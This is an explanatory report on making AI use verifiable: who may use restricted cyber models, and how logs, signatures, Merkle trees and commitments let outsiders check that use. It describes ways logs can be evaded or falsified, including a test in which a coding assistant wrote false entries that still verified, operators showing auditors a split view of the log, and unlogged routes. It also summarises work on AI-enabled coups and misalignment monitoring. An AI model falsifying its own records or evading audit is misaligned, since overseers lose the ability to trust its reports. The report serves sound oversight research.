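# Verifiable limits on when powerful AI capabilities are used and by whom

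## What has to be proved, to whom, and against whom

Verifiable limits on AI capabilities let an outsider check who used an AI model, for what, and whether someone with the authority to approve that use had done so. They concern restricted capabilities, which are things a model can do that its developer means to offer only to approved users under stated conditions. The usual example is finding and exploiting flaws in software, a skill about as useful to criminals breaking into a system as to engineers repairing it. Companies already restrict access to such models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, notes that Google's cloud platform has an explicit consent step for customers who want Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

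The operator, the organisation that runs the model, controls access to it and normally also keeps the records of who was given access. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running AI on users' own devices, describes such server-side logs as "self-certifying" because whoever produces the log also controls the system that could modify it. A regulator or foreign government that wants to know whether the limits held therefore has to rely on the operator's word.

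### One request at 02:10

Suppose a security firm has passed an operator's vetting and holds an authorisation record, a signed statement of who may use which capability, for what purpose and until when. The firm's record, A-117, permits it to use a restricted cyber model to look for flaws in the systems of one client, a regional bank, until 31 March. At 02:10 on 12 March, one of the firm's analysts sends a request, and the model responds with a working exploit for the bank's login server. A request and its response make up one invocation, and the operator's system writes a log entry for this one.

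| Field | Content | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 02:10:07 | Whose clock, and who could set it |
| Caller | The analyst's account | Who was at the keyboard |
| Model | Name and version of the cyber model | Whether that model produced the response |
| Authorisation reference | A-117 | Whether A-117 covers this target |
| Hash of request | A fingerprint of the text | What the analyst asked |
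| Hash of response | A fingerprint of the text | What the analyst did with the exploit |

Other designs record more. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* adds a hardware identifier, the model's numerical precision and the version of the serving software. The entry contains no text from the invocation, because that text describes an unrepaired hole in a bank's login server and the log is meant for other people to read.

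### Hashes, signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The algorithms in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), the US government's specification, turn a message of practically any length into a value of 160 to 512 bits. With SHA-256, the 256-bit version, the word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody can feasibly find a message to fit a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. So if the firm hands an auditor the text of its 02:10 request, the auditor can confirm that it is the text behind the log entry by hashing it and checking that the result matches the log.

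Digital signatures tie data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and computes a signature from the private key and the hash of a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key. If the firm changes "31 March" to "31 May" in A-117, the hash changes and the check fails. A valid signature shows only that somebody with the key signed. Ansari points out that even a state could not forge the signature directly and would have to attack the keys and the systems that guard them.

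A bare hash hides less than one might think. Suppose the operator publishes the hash of the client's name. There are only so many banks, and anyone with a list can hash every name on it and look for the match. A commitment, a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, avoids this by mixing in a long random number. A simple version is

c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function, m is the client's name, r is the random number and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The operator publishes c and keeps r and m. Guessing the bank no longer helps, since the guesser would have to guess r as well. Nor can the operator change its story afterwards, because it cannot find a different pair that gives the same c. If a court later demands the name, the operator hands over r and m and the court recomputes c.

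Zero-knowledge proofs go further by showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In the textbook example, a colour-blind man doubts that a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, are different. Behind his back he either swaps the balls or leaves them, then shows them to a woman with normal sight, who tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would get twenty answers right in a row only about once in a million tries. Twenty right answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red. Similarly, an operator could commit to the time of the log entry and the expiry date of A-117, then prove that the entry was made before the expiry date without disclosing either.

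*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the idea to court-ordered surveillance. Judges, law enforcement and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions and argue in zero knowledge that their behaviour is consistent. The tools run efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary. But the proof covers only the committed data, so an operator that commits to a false time can still produce a valid proof.

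### Four claims about the log

An outsider may want proof of authenticity, integrity, completeness or conformity, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

Authenticity means that the 02:10 entry comes from its stated writer and describes an invocation that took place. A signature shows only where the entry came from. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on aider, a coding assistant. They had aider protect its own record with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and then made it write false entries. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it inserted a sentence the model never produced. A second writer helps, and in the running example the firm could be one, since it has its own copy of the request and the response to compare with the entry. *Making AI-Assisted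 Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) relies on the same kind of comparison, in which an auditor checks the hash of a grant application in the signed record against the original file in the agency's submission system.

Integrity means that nobody has changed the entry since it was written. Hashes and signatures catch changes by anyone who lacks the signing key, but the operator has the key, so it can alter the entry, rebuild the chain and sign everything again. Another party can detect this if it took a copy of the hash at the time. Zhao argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that without such an independent checkpoint, a chain that passes verification may still have been rewritten.

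A log is complete if it contains every invocation. Examining the 02:10 entry cannot establish that. In a case Zhao constructed, an AI agent's signed log lists three emails and passes verification, but the mail gateway delivered four. Gaps can also occur without bad faith. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used program for driving AI coding agents, without modification, and in 19 of 28 runs with one model, its saved records lacked tool calls the model had made. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, distinguishes completeness from integrity because integrity proofs cover what is in the log, while the relevant question may be what is missing from it.

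Conformity means that the use fell within the authorisation. The entry gives the caller, the date and the model, but the target is in the request, so an auditor needs the request's text or a proof about it. The wording of A-117 matters just as much, because almost any request would conform if A-117 permitted "security testing" and named no client. In Zhao's email case, by contrast, the policy requires each approval to name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a click on "confirm" in the agent's own interface does not count.

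Purpose is even harder to verify. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose tamper-proof monitors on AI chips but concede that such a device cannot detect whether someone is looking for flaws to repair them or to exploit them. An outsider can therefore check only those terms of A-117 that are written precisely enough to compare with a record.

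### Why one proper use is easier to prove than no misuse

To show that A-117 covered the 02:10 request, the operator needs A-117, the log entry, the request text and a consistent record from another source. In Zhao's example of a compliant email, an authorisation server logs the user's approval at 10:02:11, the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15, and the agent's entry matches both logs on recipient and attachment.

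The claim "Nobody used the model outside an authorisation in March" covers everything that happened in March, including anything nobody recorded. Zhao proves that an operator's own log cannot support a claim of this form. Applied to the running example, the proof compares two possible versions of March. In the first, the logged requests were the only ones, and each was within its authorisation. In the second, the same requests took place, but at 02:40 on 12 March somebody also used the model against a different bank, through a route that writes no log. The operator's log is identical in both versions, so any rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the submitted entries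 do not help, because they are identical too.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent record-keepers are accurate. Without these generous assumptions, more histories would be possible and support would be even harder to establish.

Refuting the claim takes only one authenticated invocation that no authorisation covers. But the list of authorisations must be complete, because otherwise a missing record might have covered that invocation. In Zhao's case, if a server's log for the relevant hour is lost, the verdict on that email is "undecidable", and it would be wrong to call it a violation. Petrie and colleagues find the same asymmetry with licences for running AI chips. The licence itself is generally proof that an authority issued it, while proving that the authority issued none is technically harder. Still, a list of authorisations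 is far shorter than a list of invocations, and someone other than the operator can keep it.

One way to prove that a data centre did not run something is to account for everything it did run. Petrie and colleagues describe "compute accounting", in which chips issue receipts for all their work. If the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity, idle time included, it had no capacity left for other work. This method is better at ruling out a huge training run than a single request. If a data centre answers ten million similar requests a day and its receipts match its capacity to within 0.1 per cent, it could still hide ten thousand requests. The receipts also cover only the machines that issue them, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies undeclared computers as a gap that certificates for individual workloads leave open.

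Another way is to build the system so that no response leaves it before the entry exists. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls this completeness "by construction". The outsider then has to be convinced that the system is built this way and that nobody runs a second system beside it.

### The parties, and what counts as proof for each

The running example involves six parties. The firm and its analyst are the user, and the operator runs the model. An authoriser issues A-117, a log keeper stores the entries, an auditor examines them under a duty of confidence, and the public sees only what the others publish. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and an operator that vets its own customers and keeps its own log holds three. Dai and colleagues found a similar overlap in all sixteen AI agent frameworks they audited, where the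 program that runs the agent is the only writer of its record.

What counts as proof depends on who receives it. An auditor may read the 02:10 request and judge whether it concerns the right bank. The public cannot read the request and must rely on commitments, zero-knowledge proofs or the auditor's word. A log that the operator cannot forge also protects the firm from being falsely accused of attacking somebody else's bank.

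Proving also differs from preventing and detecting. If the analyst tries again on 1 April, after A-117 has expired, a gate that refuses the request prevents a violation. If the operator's staff notice that an account normally used in office hours was busy at 02:10, they have detected something odd. Proof is needed when someone who does not trust the operator wants to know whether the gate and the alert worked as described. Ansari makes the same distinction, calling the three enforcement, monitoring and verification. An operator can enforce its rules perfectly and still be unable to prove it, and proof of misuse may arrive after the exploit has done its damage. For the latter reason, Petrie and colleagues count it as an advantage of enforced rules that nobody has to find and punish violators.

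### Five adversaries

Ansari complains that most people writing about the governance of deployed AI assume a cooperative operator, and so never ask of a safeguard, "deployable against whom?" That question has at least five answers for the 02:10 request.

If a thief uses the analyst's password, the resulting log entry is authentic and unchanged, and its fields are within A-117, because the caller field records an account rather than a person. Login security is the main defence. The log can still help afterwards if the firm reads its own entries and finds one it does not recognise.

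An approved user who goes beyond the approved purpose is harder to catch. The analyst might aim the model at the client's competitor, which would leave a trace in the request text. But the analyst might instead test the agreed bank and then sell the exploit, and the log would not record the sale.

The operator's system administrators can bypass or corrupt the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records of AI agents, lists both as limitations. The recorder does not capture actions that bypass its gateway, and nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken full control of the machine.

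A senior executive can misuse a model without touching a machine, by telling staff to run a copy without logging or by having the company issue an authorisation that looks regular. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a few company leaders or officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber offence and use them to seize power. The paper is concerned with systems far more capable than those of early 2025, and it recommends that security against unauthorised use of models without guardrails be "robust against senior executives". In practice, this means that no one person's order or key should be enough to use such a model.

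A government that controls the operator can also give orders to the authoriser and a domestic log keeper, and forbid all three to speak. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against an unskilled malicious user. Against a state that runs the model itself, Ansari rated seventeen inadequate and three partially protective: hardware attestation (a chip's signed statement of which software it is running), cryptographic signing and rate limits. These ratings are one author's judgement and apply to a state with its own infrastructure, outside the platforms on which most of the controls depend. A government that pressures a private company has more people to silence, and some of them may be abroad. If an organisation in another country already holds the hash of the 02:10 entry, the government cannot rewrite that entry undetected, but it can still prevent the next one from being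 sent.

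## How restricted AI models are gated and recorded today

Anthropic and OpenAI both vet customers before lifting the safeguards that stop their ordinary models from doing offensive security work. They also keep most of the records themselves, so their programmes give a reasonable indication of how much an outsider could check at the end of 2026.

### Project Glasswing and the three tiers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It aimed to give defenders time to fix flaws before criminals had similarly capable models, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The group began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. Power, water, healthcare and communications companies joined in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic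 expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The US government soon influenced who got access. In late June, the Commerce Secretary cleared Anthropic to redeploy Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, stayed restricted under a government order.

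In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme that had run alongside it for six months, giving vetted security teams looser safeguards on Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, and the programme's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the rules for each.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Approved users |
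|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | The same work on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

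Individuals prove their identity with a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants the Red Team tier must also show that it does this kind of work, for example with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier together with the US government, although existing Glasswing members move into it without new approval for current models. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds grounds for refusal, including the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

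Software enforces some of the conditions. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. For other conditions, including background checks and control of outbound network traffic, the organisation "attests" that it complies. An attestation lets Anthropic hold the organisation responsible later, but it is weak evidence that the organisation complied.

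The security firm in the running example would need two approvals. By default, the Red Team tier covers only work on the firm's own systems, so the firm would have to register its client testing separately as a "managed service". It would have to explain how the service runs and name the company officer who signs off, and it could give clients only finished reports that its staff had reviewed. That approval would cover a service the firm sells, whereas A-117 covers a single client. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the application doesn't require the approvals themselves. An auditor could therefore have the full text of the 02:10 request and Anthropic's record of the firm's approval, and still not know whether the bank had agreed to the test.

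Anthropic also restricts what comes out of the model. Since August, customers of its Claude Security product have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets users steer the model. This kind of restriction also makes compliance easier to judge, because an auditor can check what the product can return without interpreting each user's purpose.

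### What Anthropic keeps, and for how long

Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for at least 30 days, under a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Automated systems scan the stored text, and by default no employee can read it. A small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after the software flags it, and each access is recorded in a "tamper-proof log" that the reviewers cannot suppress or modify. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access to their data.

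That log protects customers against a curious reviewer, but it is much weaker evidence against whoever administers it, since Anthropic mentions no copy held by an outside party. Anthropic also deletes the text of the 02:10 request soon after 11 April unless someone flags it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. An auditor who arrives in May would then have to get the text from the firm, and could trust the firm's copy only if someone had kept the hash.

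Many companies in regulated industries objected that even 30 days of data retention was too long. Anthropic then announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*), which entered public beta on 24 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains the design. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to look at the traffic. Until the system is generally available, organisations exempt from the retention rule can use the Cyber Verification Program for internal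 work with no data retention.

Whether this helps verification depends on who the adversary is. A customer with its own records can contradict an operator that misrepresents what happened or wrongly accuses it of misuse. But if the customer is misusing the model, that same customer receives the warning and holds the evidence. Anthropic's *Covered Models* notes that the company's real-time filters and enforcement systems still apply to customers with zero retention, but a filter's decision is hard to audit once the text it was based on is gone.

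Outsiders can read the programme's rules and a dated list of the models under the retention rule. An administrator at an approved organisation can see how many seats it is using and download its application. The published rules don't provide for a public register of approvals or a published hash of the logs, so an outsider would have to ask Anthropic how often anyone used Mythos in October, and under which approvals. The programme's best-known result, that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, comes from a company survey. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) notes that the survey covered a limited number of partners and that Anthropic considers the figure an undercount.

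### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and opened it more widely than Anthropic opened Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two approaches in April, when OpenAI added tiers that gave users more powerful capabilities if they passed stronger verification. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. By August, OpenAI's wider security project, Daybreak, had two tiers called Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

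OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Cyber in November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. According to *GPT-6-Cyber*, a listing in the software directory TrustList, customers need Red tier membership, a further approval for this model, and company-managed logins with multi-factor authentication. According to the same listing, each request must carry the value "daybreak_red". This value resembles the authorisation reference in the 02:10 log entry, but it identifies only a tier.

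The model itself also restricts how it is used. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. If the analyst gave the bank's systems as the scope and then moved on to a competitor's, the model should stop. But the user sets the scope, so an analyst who wanted to attack the competitor could list its systems from the start. Detecting this would require checking whether the competitor had given permission.

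By default, OpenAI has long kept the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days, according to its developer documentation. In August, Willing notes, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor frontier models without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. This gives customers more privacy, but an auditor who later wanted to recheck the monitor's result would no longer have the prompts and outputs it was based on.

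### The contractor's access to Mythos Preview

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without approval since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and an informed guess about the model's location to reach it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

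This route ran through a supplier, so the vetting of Glasswing partners had little bearing on it. Access that Anthropic had granted for one job also opened a model outside that job, and no check at the point of use required an approval specific to Mythos. The public learned of it because someone talked to a journalist. The October rules are tighter for customers, who in the two higher tiers may add only people from the team named in the application. Those rules would not by themselves close the April route, because a supplier is not a customer.

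A better log would mainly have settled conformity, meaning whether each use matched an authorisation. If every Mythos invocation had needed a reference to an authorisation record, the group's first request would have had none, or one that plainly belonged to other work, and a daily comparison of invocations with authorisations would have found it. Nobody suggested that anyone had forged or altered the records, so authenticity and integrity were not at issue.

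The group's members told Bloomberg that they had not used the model for cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic could confirm that only with a complete log of what the group had sent, including anything sent through other accounts.

### Military use and the Minab strike

Under the companies' own programmes, the vendor controls access to its model, but on classified military networks it may not even know that anyone has used the model.

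The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system built by the data company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

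Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes. But he said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*.

Such ignorance is plausible, because a classified deployment runs on computers that are not connected to the vendor's. Anthropic told a federal court in March that it could not see what military users typed into Claude or switch the model off on their systems. A vendor in this position knows which version it delivered and what the contract permits, and it can train the model beforehand to refuse certain requests. But it cannot look for patterns across thousands of requests, which is the reason for its 30-day rule elsewhere, and it learns about a particular operation only if the customer tells it.

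The Pentagon and its contractors therefore hold any useful records of the Minab strike. Even a complete log would show only whether Claude had processed data about the school, not how much the officer who approved the target relied on the model's output, which may matter more for assigning responsibility.

The vendors and the Pentagon had already disagreed over limits on use. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded contracts that allowed "all lawful purposes", arguing that the law, not a supplier's policy, should constrain the armed forces. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop them, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said its agreement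 still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It also said it would keep its own safeguards running, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved.

Both sides argued mostly about what the limits should be, although a limit on classified use means little if only the user can tell whether it was followed. OpenAI's cleared staff partly solve this problem because they may see things that Anthropic could not, but secrecy law would stop them from telling the public what they saw.

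### Who reviews the records

Outside reviewers now work inside both companies. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

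OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers can see a redaction and ask about it, while a reviewer whose scope excludes customer logs would have nothing to report about them.

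A review by METR shows why such access matters. Published in October, it assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had shown METR examples that it withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

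The review covered how models behave, not whether approved customers kept to their purposes. But Anthropic relies on monitoring for both, and the people with access were less impressed by the monitoring than a reader of the public report would have been. That is a reason to discount other published descriptions of monitoring, including those of the access programmes, and to value reviewers who can say so in public. Six people can sample records, question staff and test whether an alert fires, but they cannot read every invocation. If somebody has used a route that writes no log, they will find it only by examining the system around the log.

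### What the law requires companies to record

The European Union's AI Act sets the most explicit logging requirements. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can demand access to these logs by submitting a reasoned request. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the logs must at least include certain details, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

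None of this applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review (2026) explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties also might not cover a restricted cyber model. The Act ties the high-risk category to listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and to certain regulated products, and finding software flaws for a client is not on the list. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have required a record of Minab.

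Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their models and to track and report serious incidents, but not to log each invocation. The Act's recitals suggest that a model used only for internal processes can fall outside these duties if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used its strongest cyber model only internally could try to rely on this reading.

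California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

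Those records cover risk and incidents, so an official could not learn from a summary of an assessment who had used a model on a given day. The law defines incidents narrowly. Unauthorised access counts only if it involves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and leads to death or injury. According to the published facts, the forum group used Mythos Preview without taking its weights or hurting anyone, so its access would probably not have been reportable. The law also excludes models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable they are.

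New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California's law, it lets companies decide how to log individual requests. Once it takes effect, the European logging duty will require certain systems to keep logs and specify for how long, but it will not itself require a format that lets outsiders detect whether the company has changed them.

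## Tamper-evident logs and transparency logs

A tamper-evident log is a record that lets outsiders detect later changes and deletions but does not prevent them. A transparency log is a tamper-evident log whose history outside parties can check and compare. Researchers worked out the main designs between the late 1990s and 2013. Web browsers have relied on transparency logs for about a decade, so there is evidence of how well they work in practice.

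### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the simplest tamper-evident log, each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is entry number i and Cᵢ is the value of the chain after that entry. Suppose the operator in the running example makes eight entries on the night of 12 March, with the 02:10 request as number 4, and sends C₈ to an auditor in the morning. If an administrator later changes the account name in entry 4, then C₄ changes, which changes C₅, and so on up to C₈, which no longer matches the auditor's copy. Deleting an entry or swapping two also changes C₈, so by sending this 32-byte value, the operator commits to the content and order of all eight entries.

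*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) applies hash chains to AI records in fields such as clinical trials. Each entry has a fixed number of hashes, so a long scan and a short question produce entries of the same size. In an ordinary log, an entry's length can reveal what kind of work somebody was doing. With restricted AI, for example, an unusually long entry at 02:10 might suggest that the model had found something.

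Proving that an entry belongs to a hash chain takes more data as the chain grows, because the operator has to supply a hash for every later entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that for a random entry in a log of 80 million, this means 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

### Forward-secure keys

A logging machine usually signs or seals its entries with a secret key, and an intruder who steals the key can forge old entries as well as new ones. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed changing the key continually, so that a key stolen today cannot be used to forge yesterday's entries. This property is called forward security, or forward integrity when it applies to records.

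Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, built a logging protocol around the same idea. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere first agree on a secret starting key, A₀. For each entry, the logging machine then does four things:

1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from the current secret, Aᵢ, and the type of entry.
2. It adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain.
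3. It uses Aᵢ to compute a check value for the new end of the chain. Nobody without Aᵢ can produce this value.
4. It computes the next secret, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ.

An intruder who takes over the machine at 03:00 finds only the secret for the next entry. Because reversing a hash is infeasible, the intruder cannot recover the secret that sealed the 02:10 entry, and so can neither read that entry nor replace it with another that passes the check. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every later secret and check the whole log. The encryption step also lets the trusted machine give an auditor the keys to certain entries without letting the auditor change them.

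The intruder can still delete entries or the whole file. The trusted machine will detect the loss when it next collects the log, but cannot recover the entries. The scheme also does not protect anything written after the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey state both limits and suggest that the logging machine report more often where break-ins are more likely.

Forward security protects existing log entries from a hacker or an administrator who later turns dishonest. It does not protect against an operator that is dishonest from the start, because the operator can keep a copy of A₀ and forge any entry. If a regulator also holds A₀, it can forge entries too, and in a dispute neither side could prove which of them had done it. With digital signatures, the regulator can check entries without being able to forge them.

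### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach start from a harsher assumption, that the log keeper is the only author of the log and nobody trusts it at any time. It must therefore prove its honesty to auditors repeatedly, and the proofs have to be small. They achieve this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of in a line. For the eight entries of 12 March, the tree looks like this:

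```
                      R
              /               \
         Q1                       Q2
       /    \                   /    \
     P1      P2               P3      P4
    /  \    /  \             /  \    /  \
   L1  L2  L3  L4           L5  L6  L7  L8
```

L1 to L8 are the hashes of the eight entries. Each hash higher up covers the two directly below it, so P2 covers L3 and L4, Q1 covers P1 and P2, and the root R covers all eight entries. In the version that web browsers rely on, the log keeper puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The log keeper signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a tree head.

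An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose the security firm has a copy of entry 4 and the signed tree head. The operator sends it three hashes, L3, P1 and Q2, and the firm computes:

- L4 = H(0 ‖ entry 4)
- P2 = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
- Q1 = H(1 ‖ P1 ‖ P2)
- R = H(1 ‖ Q1 ‖ Q2)

If this R matches the one in the tree head, entry 4 is in the tree. To cheat, the operator would have to find different data with the same hash, which is not feasible. The firm doesn't see the other seven entries, but it does receive L3, the hash of its neighbour's entry. Each entry should therefore contain a long random number, so that the firm can't work out its neighbour's entry by hashing guesses and comparing them with L3.

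Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of about a million (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For the log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a complete proof of about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for the hash chain.

A consistency proof shows that the log keeper has only added to the log since an earlier tree head. Suppose an auditor saved the tree head when the log had six entries. The root at that time was H(1 ‖ Q1 ‖ P3), because entries 7 and 8 did not exist yet. The operator now presents the tree head for eight entries and sends Q1, P3 and P4. The auditor makes two calculations:

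- H(1 ‖ Q1 ‖ P3), which must equal the old root
- H(1 ‖ Q1 ‖ H(1 ‖ P3 ‖ P4)), which must equal the new root

Q1 and P3 together cover the first six entries. Both roots are computed using these two hashes, so those entries are the same in both trees. If the operator had changed entry 4, Q1 would have changed too. The old Q1 would then fail the second calculation, and the new Q1 would fail the first. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes, and the auditor can check it without reading any entries.

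Crosby and Wallach also add labels to the tree. If every entry is labelled with its authorisation number, and each hash higher up comes with a list of all the numbers below it, an auditor can ask for every entry under A-117. The operator returns those entries and, for each branch it leaves out, a hash and a list that doesn't include A-117. The auditor then knows that the answer includes every entry labelled A-117 in the log. The same method works for time ranges, and it lets the operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. These proofs cover only what someone entered in the log, and they don't show that the entries were labelled correctly.

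### Split views

Each of these proofs is relative to a tree head, and an operator can sign conflicting tree heads to show different parties different logs, which is called a split view. Suppose the authoriser had revoked A-117 at midnight and the operator answered the 02:10 request anyway. The firm expects to find its request in the log, so the operator shows the firm a tree in which entry 4 is that request and shows the auditor a second tree in which entry 4 is something harmless. The firm gets a valid inclusion proof, the auditor gets valid consistency proofs for months, and neither has any sign that the other is looking at a different log.

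An operator that creates a split view must maintain both trees for as long as the log exists. The two trees differ at entry 4, so no consistency proof can connect a later tree head of one to an earlier tree head of the other. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) describes such a fork as permanent and easily detectable in a similar type of log, which records the encryption keys of messaging app users.

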